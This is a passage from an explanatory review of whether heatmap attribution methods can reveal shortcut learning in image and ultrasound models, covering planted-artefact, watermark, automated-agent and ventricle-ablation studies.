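| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about artefacts, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3. The explanations apparently made people somewhat doubtful, but none of these groups clearly rejected the model, since a 3 means undecided.

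Among participants with heatmaps, knowing about possible artefacts did not change the medians. Only the informed participants with concept scores rejected the reliant model, with a median of 2, presumably because a concept score can be computed for the artefact itself and so directly measures the model's reliance on it.

Even this result is weaker than it first appears, because informed participants with concept scores also rated the normal model one point lower than uninformed ones did. The gap between the two models was one point in both groups, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

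### A heatmap cannot mark a missing patch

Researchers found the copyright tag in the Pascal VOC horse photographs through heatmaps without suspecting it, an apparent exception to these findings. The tag was in many of the test photographs too, so anyone who looked at enough heatmaps of horses would come across one. Adebayo and colleagues advise that confirming reliance on a visible artefact requires heatmaps of images that contain it, computed for the class it is tied to. An engineer who doesn't know about the artefact can meet these conditions only by luck.

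A heatmap can't mark an artefact that isn't in the image. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a classifier that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom-right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unaltered. The classifier learned to use the square, and often labelled sheep without it as cows.

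For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A developer might conclude that the classifier had used the right part of the image and confused two similar animals. The outside share would presumably be low as well, although the mistake came from the background. Covering parts of the image would not help either, because the square is missing from it. The developer would have to add the square, which requires knowing about it.

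Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images instead. Their method first finds the training images that matter most for a given test image. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\mathcal L$ for its error on an image, the score of a training image is

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\text{training image}),\;\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\text{test image})\big)$$

The gradients describe how the parameters should change to reduce the error on each image. If they point in similar directions, $S$ is close to 1, and training a little more on the training image should also reduce the error on the other image. If they point in opposite directions, $S$ is negative, and more training on that image should increase the other's error. The method then computes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap of that image.

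For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap of the most influential one highlighted the square. The method didn't require anyone to add the square to the test image or guess that it mattered, but someone still had to look at the result and recognise the square as a problem. That would be harder if the artefact were a blur.

The sheep are only one example, but Bacha and George also ran a larger test with small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They added a patch to the dog training images, varying the proportion from none to all. As the proportion rose, the network labelled more ships with a patch as dogs, and a larger share of the strongest attribution in the training images fell on the patch. This makes it less likely that the method highlights any bright patch regardless of its effect. However, this time they also added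 the patch to the test images, so the experiment shows that the method can confirm a known shortcut but doesn't show that it can discover an unknown one.

### An agent that proposes and tests shortcuts

Another approach is to list possible shortcuts and test each one by experiment, so that finding a shortcut no longer depends on someone inspecting an image that contains it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues automated this in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), using an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run the vision model on any image, look up the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new images and edit existing ones.

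The agent begins with several hypotheses, such as that a model scores teddy bears higher in classrooms, and runs experiments until it settles on one. A separate copy of the language model then describes ten images that should score high if the hypothesis is right and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' scores are too close, the agent examines the exceptions and starts another round. In the teddy bear example, the agent found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting.

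Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models deliberately built to rely on a particular attribute. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checks for that attribute. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach and a lower score to other birds. The attributes included colours, materials, settings, and the age or sex of a person in the picture.

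The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of testing. They also predicted the scores better than descriptions from three simpler systems: one that looked only at the highest-scoring photographs, one that ran experiments but did not check its conclusion, and one that took the best answer from ten such runs. For models that relied strongly on the planted attribute, GPT-4 judged the agent's description closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of comparisons. This advantage is modest, since the figure would be 50% if the descriptions were equally good. The preference rate also doesn't measure how often the agent found the planted attribute.

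Ten further models each had two planted attributes. When a model needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in four out of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one out of five. The researchers suspect that it tended to stop once it had found one. The system that did not check its conclusion never found both.

The agent also found apparent shortcuts in two widely used models, CLIP and a version of the YOLOv8 detector trained for driving. Li and colleagues then tested for these shortcuts using real photographs with and without the relevant attribute. The table gives the average scores.

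| Model | Object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP | Scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8 | Cyclist | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

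The result for pedestrians would be alarming in a self-driving car, since people also cross the road where there is no crossing. But the photographs with a crossing may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the people in them may be closer to the camera and easier to see. Removing the crossing from those photographs would be a better test.

### Shortcuts the agent might not think of

An agent can only test the hypotheses it proposes. Li and colleagues' agent did worse on models with unusual biases, such as a tie detector that favours women, probably because these contradict the language model's prior assumptions. The benchmark also had no hospital tags, stripes or blurred backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the agent would have found the artefacts Adebayo and colleagues planted. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now well out of date, and a current model would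 probably propose better hypotheses.

The search for shortcuts can depend less on the agent's expectations if it starts from the vision model's mistakes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares images that a model gets wrong or is unsure about with images it classifies confidently. One AI model describes both groups in words, another uses the differences to suggest possible shortcuts, and image edits test each suggestion. Alavi reports that the method named the main shortcuts on five of six benchmark datasets, including a watermark and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. In a keyword count fixed in advance, the method succeeded on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two under a strict one, mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals.

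Alavi also found that such tests can confirm shortcuts that don't exist. The method first compared each edit with minor pixel changes, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. This happened because almost any large edit changes the score of an image about which the model was unusually sure or unsure. When Alavi compared each edit with placebo edits instead, the false confirmations disappeared and the real ones from the first round remained, but Alavi made this change only after seeing the first results.

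Shortcuts can also be harder to detect when an image contains several. When Alavi planted eight in the same images, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still supported it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the model's score found all eight. The spurious score also counts changed predictions, so it could miss a shortcut for the same reason.

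The weakest part of Alavi's method was the image editor. When the method had to generate its own edits, only 14% to 43% of those that passed its checks changed the type of background.

Methods that describe images in words have another blind spot. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected associations in models like CLIP by captioning a collection of images and counting what the captions mention. A model may favour a feature that is more common among its top-ranked images for a query than in the whole collection. For example, when they searched photographs of faces for "good", one model favoured smiling people.

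The captions do not have to be very accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions a feature in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected difference in the captions is then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The observed difference has the right sign as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But if the captioner never mentions blurred backgrounds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however strongly the model is biased towards such backgrounds.

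If someone suspects that a classifier relies on a property of the whole image, they can test this by editing that property, even if a heatmap can't show it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such a test for classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained the classifiers on data in which the view of the X-ray was linked to the diagnosis, then used a generative model to change the view of each test image. As the link became stronger, the classifiers' ability to separate sick from healthy patients fell towards chance on the edited images. It declined more gradually on the original images, so testing on those alone would have missed much of the problem.

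## Watermarked cats and dogs: whether heatmaps follow what a model learned

In the X-ray and dog experiments, heatmaps often marked a planted tag even when the network did not rely on it. The heatmaps may therefore depend more on what stands out in an image than on what the model has learned. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training networks on the same photographs with and without a misleading watermark. Two earlier tests had shown that some heatmaps depend little on the model.

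### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

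The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps from before and after randomisation also remained similar in absolute value, but when the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the picture show up in the map even if the gradient is random.

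In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of this work, which had used absolute values on images of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of such an image is black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network. These shared zeros make any two maps look alike. Without the black pixels, the correlation between maps fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two random gradients, and with the signs kept, it fell to zero.

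Other researchers replied by questioning the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that if a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They paired photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

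Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise would do extremely well on the randomization test, because it changes completely every time. A faithful map should keep some of its pattern, since the lower layers still discard the same information as before. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass. Researchers still run it on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

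### Regions that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues use a stricter test, a disconnected grid of four photographs in which the output being explained is connected to only one photograph, so any attribution to the other three is a mistake. Gradient-based methods made almost no such mistakes, because the gradient is exactly zero for the unconnected photographs. Occlusion also did well, but RISE gave noisy maps because its random masks hide parts of several photographs at once.

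The researchers put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel, so it marked both photographs, although only one could affect the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, reports that the methods behaved similarly on a dataset of much smaller pictures.

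Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same problem in a single photograph. They trained a network with some connections permanently cut, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect its output. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive scores to parts of that strip.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can detect attribution to pixels that cannot affect the output, but cannot show that the remaining attribution is correct. When they let all four photographs affect the output, the pixel maps of gradient-based methods had positive scores almost as often outside the relevant photograph as inside it. Nearly every pixel in an ordinary image can affect the output, so a good result on the disconnected grid doesn't show that a method can distinguish a shortcut from a harmless detail.

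### One watermark and three training sets

Clark and colleagues used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 pixels square. They added a pale, translucent logo with text to the upper part of some of them. The logo's 1,983 pixels cover about 12% of the image.

The researchers made three training sets from the same photographs. In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue to the label. In the second, it was on half of each, and in the third, it was absent. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the photographs and five random starts. The networks are called shortcut, half-and-half and watermark-free networks, respectively.

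The table gives each group's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Networks | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half-and-half | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Watermark-free | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

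The shortcut networks' performance fell from 0.92 when the watermark was mostly on dogs to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats, so they had clearly learned to use it. Their performance on photographs without any watermark was in between, probably because its absence lowers every dog score and leaves the ranking of the photographs largely intact. The half-and-half networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

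### What the heatmaps might follow

The researchers made heatmaps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two versions of LRP and deconvolution, an older method closely related to guided backpropagation. They then computed the relative importance in the watermark (RIW):

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p\in W}|R(p)|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}|R(p)|}$$

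Here $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $|R(p)|$ is the absolute attribution at pixel $p$, averaged over the three colour channels. A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels get as much attribution as the average pixel. A value of 2 means they get twice as much, so about 24% of the attribution falls on 12% of the image.

Clark and colleagues compared four explanations for a high value, each with a different prediction.

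| What attribution might follow | Where the watermark should get high attribution |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | Mainly in the shortcut networks |
| Help in interpreting other features | In the half-and-half networks too, but not in the watermark-free ones |
| Novelty | Only in the watermark-free networks |
| Visual prominence | In all networks, whenever the watermark is present |

They also allowed that none of these might be right, or that several might be true at once. Only the first one listed would make heatmaps a reliable way to find shortcuts.

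### The watermark stood out in all the networks

The table gives the mean RIW for watermarked photographs of cats. The values for dogs were slightly lower. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Method | Shortcut | Half-and-half | Watermark-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
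| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

For the same cats without the watermark, every value was between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore attracted attribution in all three groups of networks, and most of all in those trained without watermarked images. An engineer who compared these heatmaps would probably suspect those networks first of relying on the watermark.

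The researchers measured each influence by $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in RIW that it explains. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether a network came from the shortcut group or the half-and-half group explained only 2% to 3%. The shortcut networks had slightly higher RIW values on average, as they should if attribution partly follows what a model has learned.

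The 2% to 3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because it combines photographs with and without the watermark. Without the watermark, RIW is close to 1 for every network, so most of the variation comes from the watermark's presence and cannot be due to training. For watermarked photographs alone, the published means and standard errors suggest that the difference between these two groups explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. That is still too small to identify a shortcut from one network's heatmaps. An engineer who sees an RIW of 1.8 cannot tell whether it would have been 1.7 without the shortcut.

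Variable watermark positions gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on the logo always being in the same place.

### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

Clark and colleagues also applied an edge detector to the photographs. It compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no information about cats, dogs or the networks. Its mean RIW for watermarked cats was 1.79, close to the values for most methods in the shortcut and half-and-half networks. Using the image's brightness as the heatmap gave 1.40.

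To separate the effects of edges and brightness, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest colour and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the new shortcut networks relied on the watermark about as much as before. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the link disappeared. But GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent, as did Integrated Gradients for the shortcut and half-and-half networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

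The researchers conclude that many of the heatmaps mainly follow raw pixel values. The choice of baseline probably explains much of this. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP used a baseline of zero, which is black in the ordinary encoding and white in the reversed one. A pale watermark is therefore close to the baseline only in the reversed encoding, and pixels close to the baseline get low scores however much the network relies on them. A different baseline might reduce the problem, but users often keep the default, as Clark and colleagues did.

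In a second experiment, the researchers changed the lightness of whole photographs. They took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, so lightness was a clue to the label. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the label, a much larger drop than in the watermark experiment.

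The measure this time compared attribution on the lightness values with the average for all three. For four of the five methods, brighter pictures had more attribution on lightness and darker ones had less, whether or not the networks had learned to use lightness. One would expect this if the maps largely reflect the size of the input numbers.

Unlike the other methods, deconvolution gave more attribution to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut. Heatmaps can therefore sometimes follow what a model has learned. But deconvolution did no better than the other methods with the watermark, so this result is not a good reason to trust it in general.

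### Features that help without predicting the label

A heatmap can correctly show what a model uses and still mark a suppressor, a feature that holds no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove unwanted variation from another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that many attribution methods highlight suppressors, as do the weights of simple linear models.

Suppose one pixel lies on the animal and another on a plain wall beside it. The animal pixel is 3 for dogs and 1 for cats, and the wall pixel is 0. A watermark that is equally common on dogs and cats adds 2 to both pixels.

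| Picture | Animal pixel | Wall pixel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog with watermark | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat with watermark | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An animal pixel of 3 could mean a dog without a watermark or a cat with one. The wall pixel alone doesn't predict the animal, but subtracting it from the animal pixel removes the effect of the watermark and makes every answer correct, so a good model would use the wall pixel.

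In this example, relying on the background makes the model more accurate, but the outside share would look alarming. The model's cat score is a constant plus the wall pixel minus the animal pixel. For a cat with a watermark, the wall contributes +2 and the animal −3, so all the positive attribution is on the background and the outside share is 1. The model does rely on the background, since covering the wall would also change the output, but training it to ignore the wall would cause mistakes.

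Clark and colleagues warn that an engineer could mistake a suppressor for a shortcut and try to fix a model that already works well. They also point out that deletion tests give heatmaps higher scores for marking suppressors, because removing a suppressor lowers accuracy. These tests are therefore useful for measuring what a model uses, but not for deciding whether it has learned a spurious correlation.

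It is unclear whether the half-and-half networks used the watermark as a suppressor. If they had, and the heatmaps reflected it, their RIW should have been higher than that of the watermark-free networks, but it was lower. They may have learned to ignore the watermark.

### How far the results apply

Apparently no one has published a reply to the study, but some of the objections to the 2018 test apply here too. The most important is that Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their measure shows how much attribution the watermark got but not whether it counted for "dog" or "cat". The watermark should be evidence for "dog" in a shortcut network, while any effect it has in a half-and-half network should mostly cancel out. If the watermark's pixels scored +30 and −10 in one network and +20 and −20 in another, the absolute total would be 40 in both, but the sums would be 20 and 0.

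The researchers chose absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that was not specific to one class. The outside share uses only positive scores for a chosen class and might separate the networks better, but nobody seems to have checked this on the same images. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives some reason to think that comparing classes would help. It modified LRP and a simpler gradient method to account for all the labels' scores, and both then passed the weight-randomisation test.

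The high values for the watermark-free networks also may not be a fault in the heatmaps, because a faithful heatmap should mark the watermark if it changed the output. These networks had learned nothing about watermarks, but their AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test photographs had one, and to 0.847 when the watermark was mostly on photographs of dogs. The further drop suggests that the watermark tended to push their scores towards "cat", although the results varied considerably between networks.

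Clark and colleagues mainly tested whether attribution follows information about the label. Most attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, are not guaranteed to do this. A more direct test of faithfulness would measure how much adding the watermark changes each photograph's dog score and compare that change with the signed attribution on the watermark. The researchers had both versions of every test photograph, but the paper reports only the AUROC on each test set. The edge detector and the reversed colours still give good reason to doubt the heatmaps, but the comparison between groups of networks is less conclusive than it first appears.

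This distinction is of little help to an engineer who wants to know whether the model has learned a misleading link. She can't tell from a heatmap that marks every prominent object, even if each of those objects slightly affects the output.

The study is also fairly narrow. It used small networks with three convolutional layers, two sets of photographs and five methods with their default settings. It did not test Grad-CAM or any masking method, such as occlusion, RISE or Kernel SHAP. The researchers chose a standard design to allow comparison with earlier work, and they say that other designs might give more nuanced results. However, the false alarm measure in the X-ray and dog study showed a similar problem with different networks and artefacts, so the problem is probably not limited to this setup.

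The results also affect how researchers should test attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common test from text classification, in which researchers plant a shortcut, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the heatmap ranks it near the top. An edge detector could pass an image version of this test if the planted shortcut had sharp edges. Adding a model that does not use the shortcut would reveal this flaw, because the edge detector would mark the shortcut for that model too. Clark and colleagues also recommend planting features that blend into the picture.

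### What this means for the horse tag

Clark and colleagues chose a watermark because of the copyright tag in the Pascal VOC horse photographs. A heatmap had highlighted this tag, which was linked to the horse label. They argue that this match may have been a coincidence, since a heatmap could have highlighted the tag for its sharp edges alone. They therefore want researchers to re-examine this and other well-known successes of heatmaps.

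The conclusion about the horse tag holds up because it rests on edits to the images, not on the heatmap. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed or added the tag, the Fisher vector model's output changed. The heatmap showed them what to edit.

Some evidence also suggests that the heatmap marked the tag for reasons beyond its prominence. For the same photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. If prominence were the only cause, the tag should have stood out in both models' heatmaps. This comparison is less controlled than the one with cats and dogs, because the two models' inputs and LRP rules differed. The tag was also much smaller than the watermark, which may have made the network's heatmaps less likely to highlight it.

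## Heart ultrasound: checking the overlap score by replacing the ventricle

The watermark experiments compared networks that differed in a known way. A hospital usually has only one finished model, but it can replace part of the input and see whether the output changes. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) applied this test to two models that estimate heart function from ultrasound videos. Both models' heatmaps overlapped well with the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, but replacing the ventricle hardly changed one model's estimates for most videos.

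### Estimating how much blood a heartbeat pumps

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that one heartbeat pumps out. As *Learning from Scarce Labels* (2026) explains, clinicians commonly trace the ventricle's inner wall on ultrasound images and estimate its volume at its fullest ($V_{\text{ED}}$) and at its emptiest ($V_{\text{ES}}$):

$$\text{EF}=\frac{V_{\text{ED}}-V_{\text{ES}}}{V_{\text{ED}}}\times 100\%$$

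A ventricle that shrinks from 120 to 50 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 58%.

Han and Kim used EchoNet-Dynamic, a collection of 10,030 ultrasound videos in which experts traced the ventricle in two frames, one where it was fullest and one where it was emptiest. They trained two models to predict the ejection fraction from 32-frame clips: R(2+1)D, a convolutional network for video, and VideoMAE, a transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of ultrasound videos.

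On the validation videos, R(2+1)D's ejection fraction predictions were off by 4.69 percentage points on average and VideoMAE's by 6.82. (The paper gives these errors in millilitres, but an ejection fraction is a percentage.) R(2+1)D can do slightly better. *The segmentation ceiling* (Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 4.01 points when its predictions were averaged over many clips from each test video.

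VideoMAE's error is fairly large for this task. According to *SLIViT*, the ejection fractions in this dataset have a standard deviation of 12.4 points. If they followed a normal distribution, always guessing the mean would give an average error of about 10 points. A model that does little better probably doesn't respond strongly to any part of the video.

### Measuring chance with random maps

Han and Kim made the heatmaps for R(2+1)D with Grad-CAM and those for VideoMAE with a method that combines attention weights and gradients. Both methods give a 7 by 7 grid. Han and Kim kept the cells above the 70th percentile and computed the overlap score, the fraction of the highlighted attribution that falls inside the traced ventricle.

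Researchers who report a chance level usually use the ventricle's share of the image area, which assumes that an uninformative map spreads its attribution evenly. Han and Kim argue that real maps are never even, because the network's design gives them structure. They therefore generated random maps, scored them the same way as the real ones, and averaged the scores to get chance levels of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. A raw overlap of 0.50 would be about 3 times chance for an adult and 4 times for a child.

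The grid is coarse, and a cell counts as part of the ventricle if more than 20% of it lies inside the expert's tracing. The ventricle on the grid is therefore usually larger than the one the expert drew. Measuring with random maps automatically accounts for this enlargement, which is an advantage over using the area of the original tracing.

The paper doesn't report the area shares, so it is unclear how much the measurement changed. The paper attributes the lower level for children to their smaller ventricles, which an area ratio would also reflect.

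Random maps may also be too easy to beat. The ventricle is in roughly the same place in most videos of this standard view, so a map that highlighted the same cells every time could score well above chance regardless of the video's content. The pointing game has a similar weakness when objects are usually in the centre. Comparing each heatmap with another patient's tracing would show how much of the overlap comes from the ventricle's usual position, but Han and Kim do not report this test.

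### Replacing the ventricle and an equal area

To test whether a model uses the ventricle, the researchers removed it and recorded how much the estimate changed. They filled the ventricle's cells in all 32 frames with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the same scan, because the model might react to a black patch.

Random pixels can also disturb a model, so Han and Kim repeated the replacement on the same number of cells outside the ventricle and subtracted the effect:

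$$u=|\text{EF}_{\text{abl}}-\text{EF}_0|-|\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}}-\text{EF}_0|$$

$\text{EF}_0$ is the model's original estimate, $\text{EF}_{\text{abl}}$ is its estimate without the ventricle, and $\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}}$ is its estimate without the control cells. Suppose a model estimates 60% for the original video, 48% without the ventricle and 58% without the control cells. The changes are 12 and 2 points, so $u$ is 10, and removing the ventricle changes the estimate 6 times as much as removing the control cells. Other image studies use similar controls. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the effect of blurring a selected patch with that of blurring a random one.

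When $u$ is small, the model may still be using something outside the tracing, such as a valve, and the heatmap may be marking it correctly. To test this, the researchers also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle and compared the effect with the same kind of control. Each video falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its estimate changed only when the ventricle was replaced, only when the highlighted cells were replaced, in both tests, or in neither. The paper gives figures for two of the groups, and the last row of the table is the remainder.

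| What changed the estimate | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region | 62% | 13% |
| Only the highlighted cells outside the ventricle | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| The ventricle, alone or as well as the highlighted cells | about 35% | about 82% |

Heatmaps that correctly mark something the expert left out are therefore rare. The VideoMAE figures come from 600 videos and the R(2+1)D figures from 1,255, and the paper does not explain the difference.

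Because the filling is random, a second attempt could put the same video in another group. Han and Kim therefore ran two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, with three random fillings each, and computed the reliability of the combined result:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(A,B)}{\text{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}$$

$\lambda$ would be 1 if the batches agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. It was between 0.90 and 0.98, so random variation had little effect on the groups. However, a problem common to all the fillings would not lower $\lambda$.

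### High overlap where the ventricle made no difference

The table compares the overlap scores with the results of the replacement test. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for R(2+1)D on 1,182 ultrasound videos of children.

| Model and patients | Overlap, relative to chance | Effect of the ventricle, relative to control | Videos where neither region mattered | Overlap in those videos, relative to chance | AUC |
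|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% | 3.39 | 0.52 |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% | 2.42 | 0.67 |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% | 2.42 | 0.70 |

R(2+1)D looks 18% better than VideoMAE on adults when judged by overlap, but the two models differ by a factor of three in the replacement test. Heatmap overlap also separated models poorly in the noise tests on ImageNet classifiers.

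In the videos where neither region mattered, VideoMAE's heatmaps still overlapped with the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, almost as much as across all its videos. An engineer looking at one of these heatmaps would see the correct anatomy highlighted and could not tell that removing it made no difference.

The AUC in the last column measures how well overlap picks out the videos in which the model depends on the ventricle (those with a large $u$). It is the same measure as the AUROC in the watermark experiments. VideoMAE's AUC of 0.52 is about chance. R(2+1)D's 0.67 is better, but still too low for overlap to be a reliable guide to individual videos.

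In Han and Kim's results, R(2+1)D's overlap is higher for children than for adults, but its dependence on the ventricle is much lower. This contradicts their conclusion that overlap ranks models correctly and only understates the differences between them.

The contrast between 18% and a factor of three also overstates the problem somewhat. An overlap score can't exceed 1, which is about 6 times chance for adults, while the effect of replacing the ventricle relative to the control has no upper limit, so there is no reason to expect the two to grow in proportion. The 18% is also uncertain. Han and Kim trained VideoMAE three times, and the raw overlaps average 0.497, which is 3.0 times chance rather than the reported 3.55. They may have averaged the ratios for individual videos. But if the 4.20 for R(2+1)D comes from dividing the average overlap by chance, the gap in overlap is closer to 40%.

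They recommend reporting the AUC alongside overlap, partly because it varied eight times less across the three VideoMAE runs. This is a weak argument because all three AUCs were close to 0.5, and a heatmap with no information about what the model depends on would also stay near 0.5 every time.

### Why replacing two frames gave the wrong answer

Replacing the ventricle in every frame changed VideoMAE's estimate twice as much as the control did. The researchers also tried replacing it in only the two of 32 frames that experts had traced. The estimate then changed by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 points for the control, and in 95% of the videos neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered. The two-frame test alone would have suggested that the model ignores the ventricle.

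The two-frame test failed because the other 30 frames still show the ventricle. The frames just before and after the fullest one show it at almost the same size, so the model loses very little information. The test shows only whether the model needs those two particular frames.

VideoMAE's heatmaps were also no stronger on the two frames that define the ejection fraction. The attribution on them was 0.985 times what an even spread over the clip would give. Han and Kim take this as further evidence that no small set of frames is necessary. That is plausible, but a method that always spread its attribution evenly over time would produce the same figure.

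### Other reasons why the two models might differ

Each model's heatmaps came from a different attribution method, so the gap in overlap may be due to the methods as much as the models, as the traffic-sign results suggest. The test that replaces the ventricle avoids this problem because it uses the expert's tracing instead of a heatmap.

However, the test may favour one type of network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, started from small sets of patches that were enough for a confident prediction, and counted how many smaller combinations kept at least half of the original confidence. They found about 300 per image for a ResNet-50 and about 7,300 for a Swin transformer. If video models behave similarly, VideoMAE may simply cope better than R(2+1)D when part of the image is missing. The control corrects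 for a general reaction to random pixels, but not for this difference.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that, besides removing information, a replacement may conflict with the rest of the input and put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Random speckle in the middle of a beating heart probably conflicts with its surroundings more than speckle near the edge of the scan, so some of the effect of replacing the ventricle could come from this conflict.

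Han and Kim say that their filling preserves brightness and destroys only structure, so a model that relied on the position of the dark area would count as not using the ventricle. This seems doubtful, because blood looks dark on ultrasound, and they took the filling from outside the ventricle and left out the darkest pixels. The filling therefore probably made the ventricle brighter, which would affect such a model's output.

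As the paper describes them, the control cells could lie anywhere outside the ventricle and the highlighted region, including the black corners around the fan-shaped scan. They also don't have to touch each other, while the ventricle is one connected area. A control region of similar shape inside the scan would be a fairer comparison.

### When another region holds the same information

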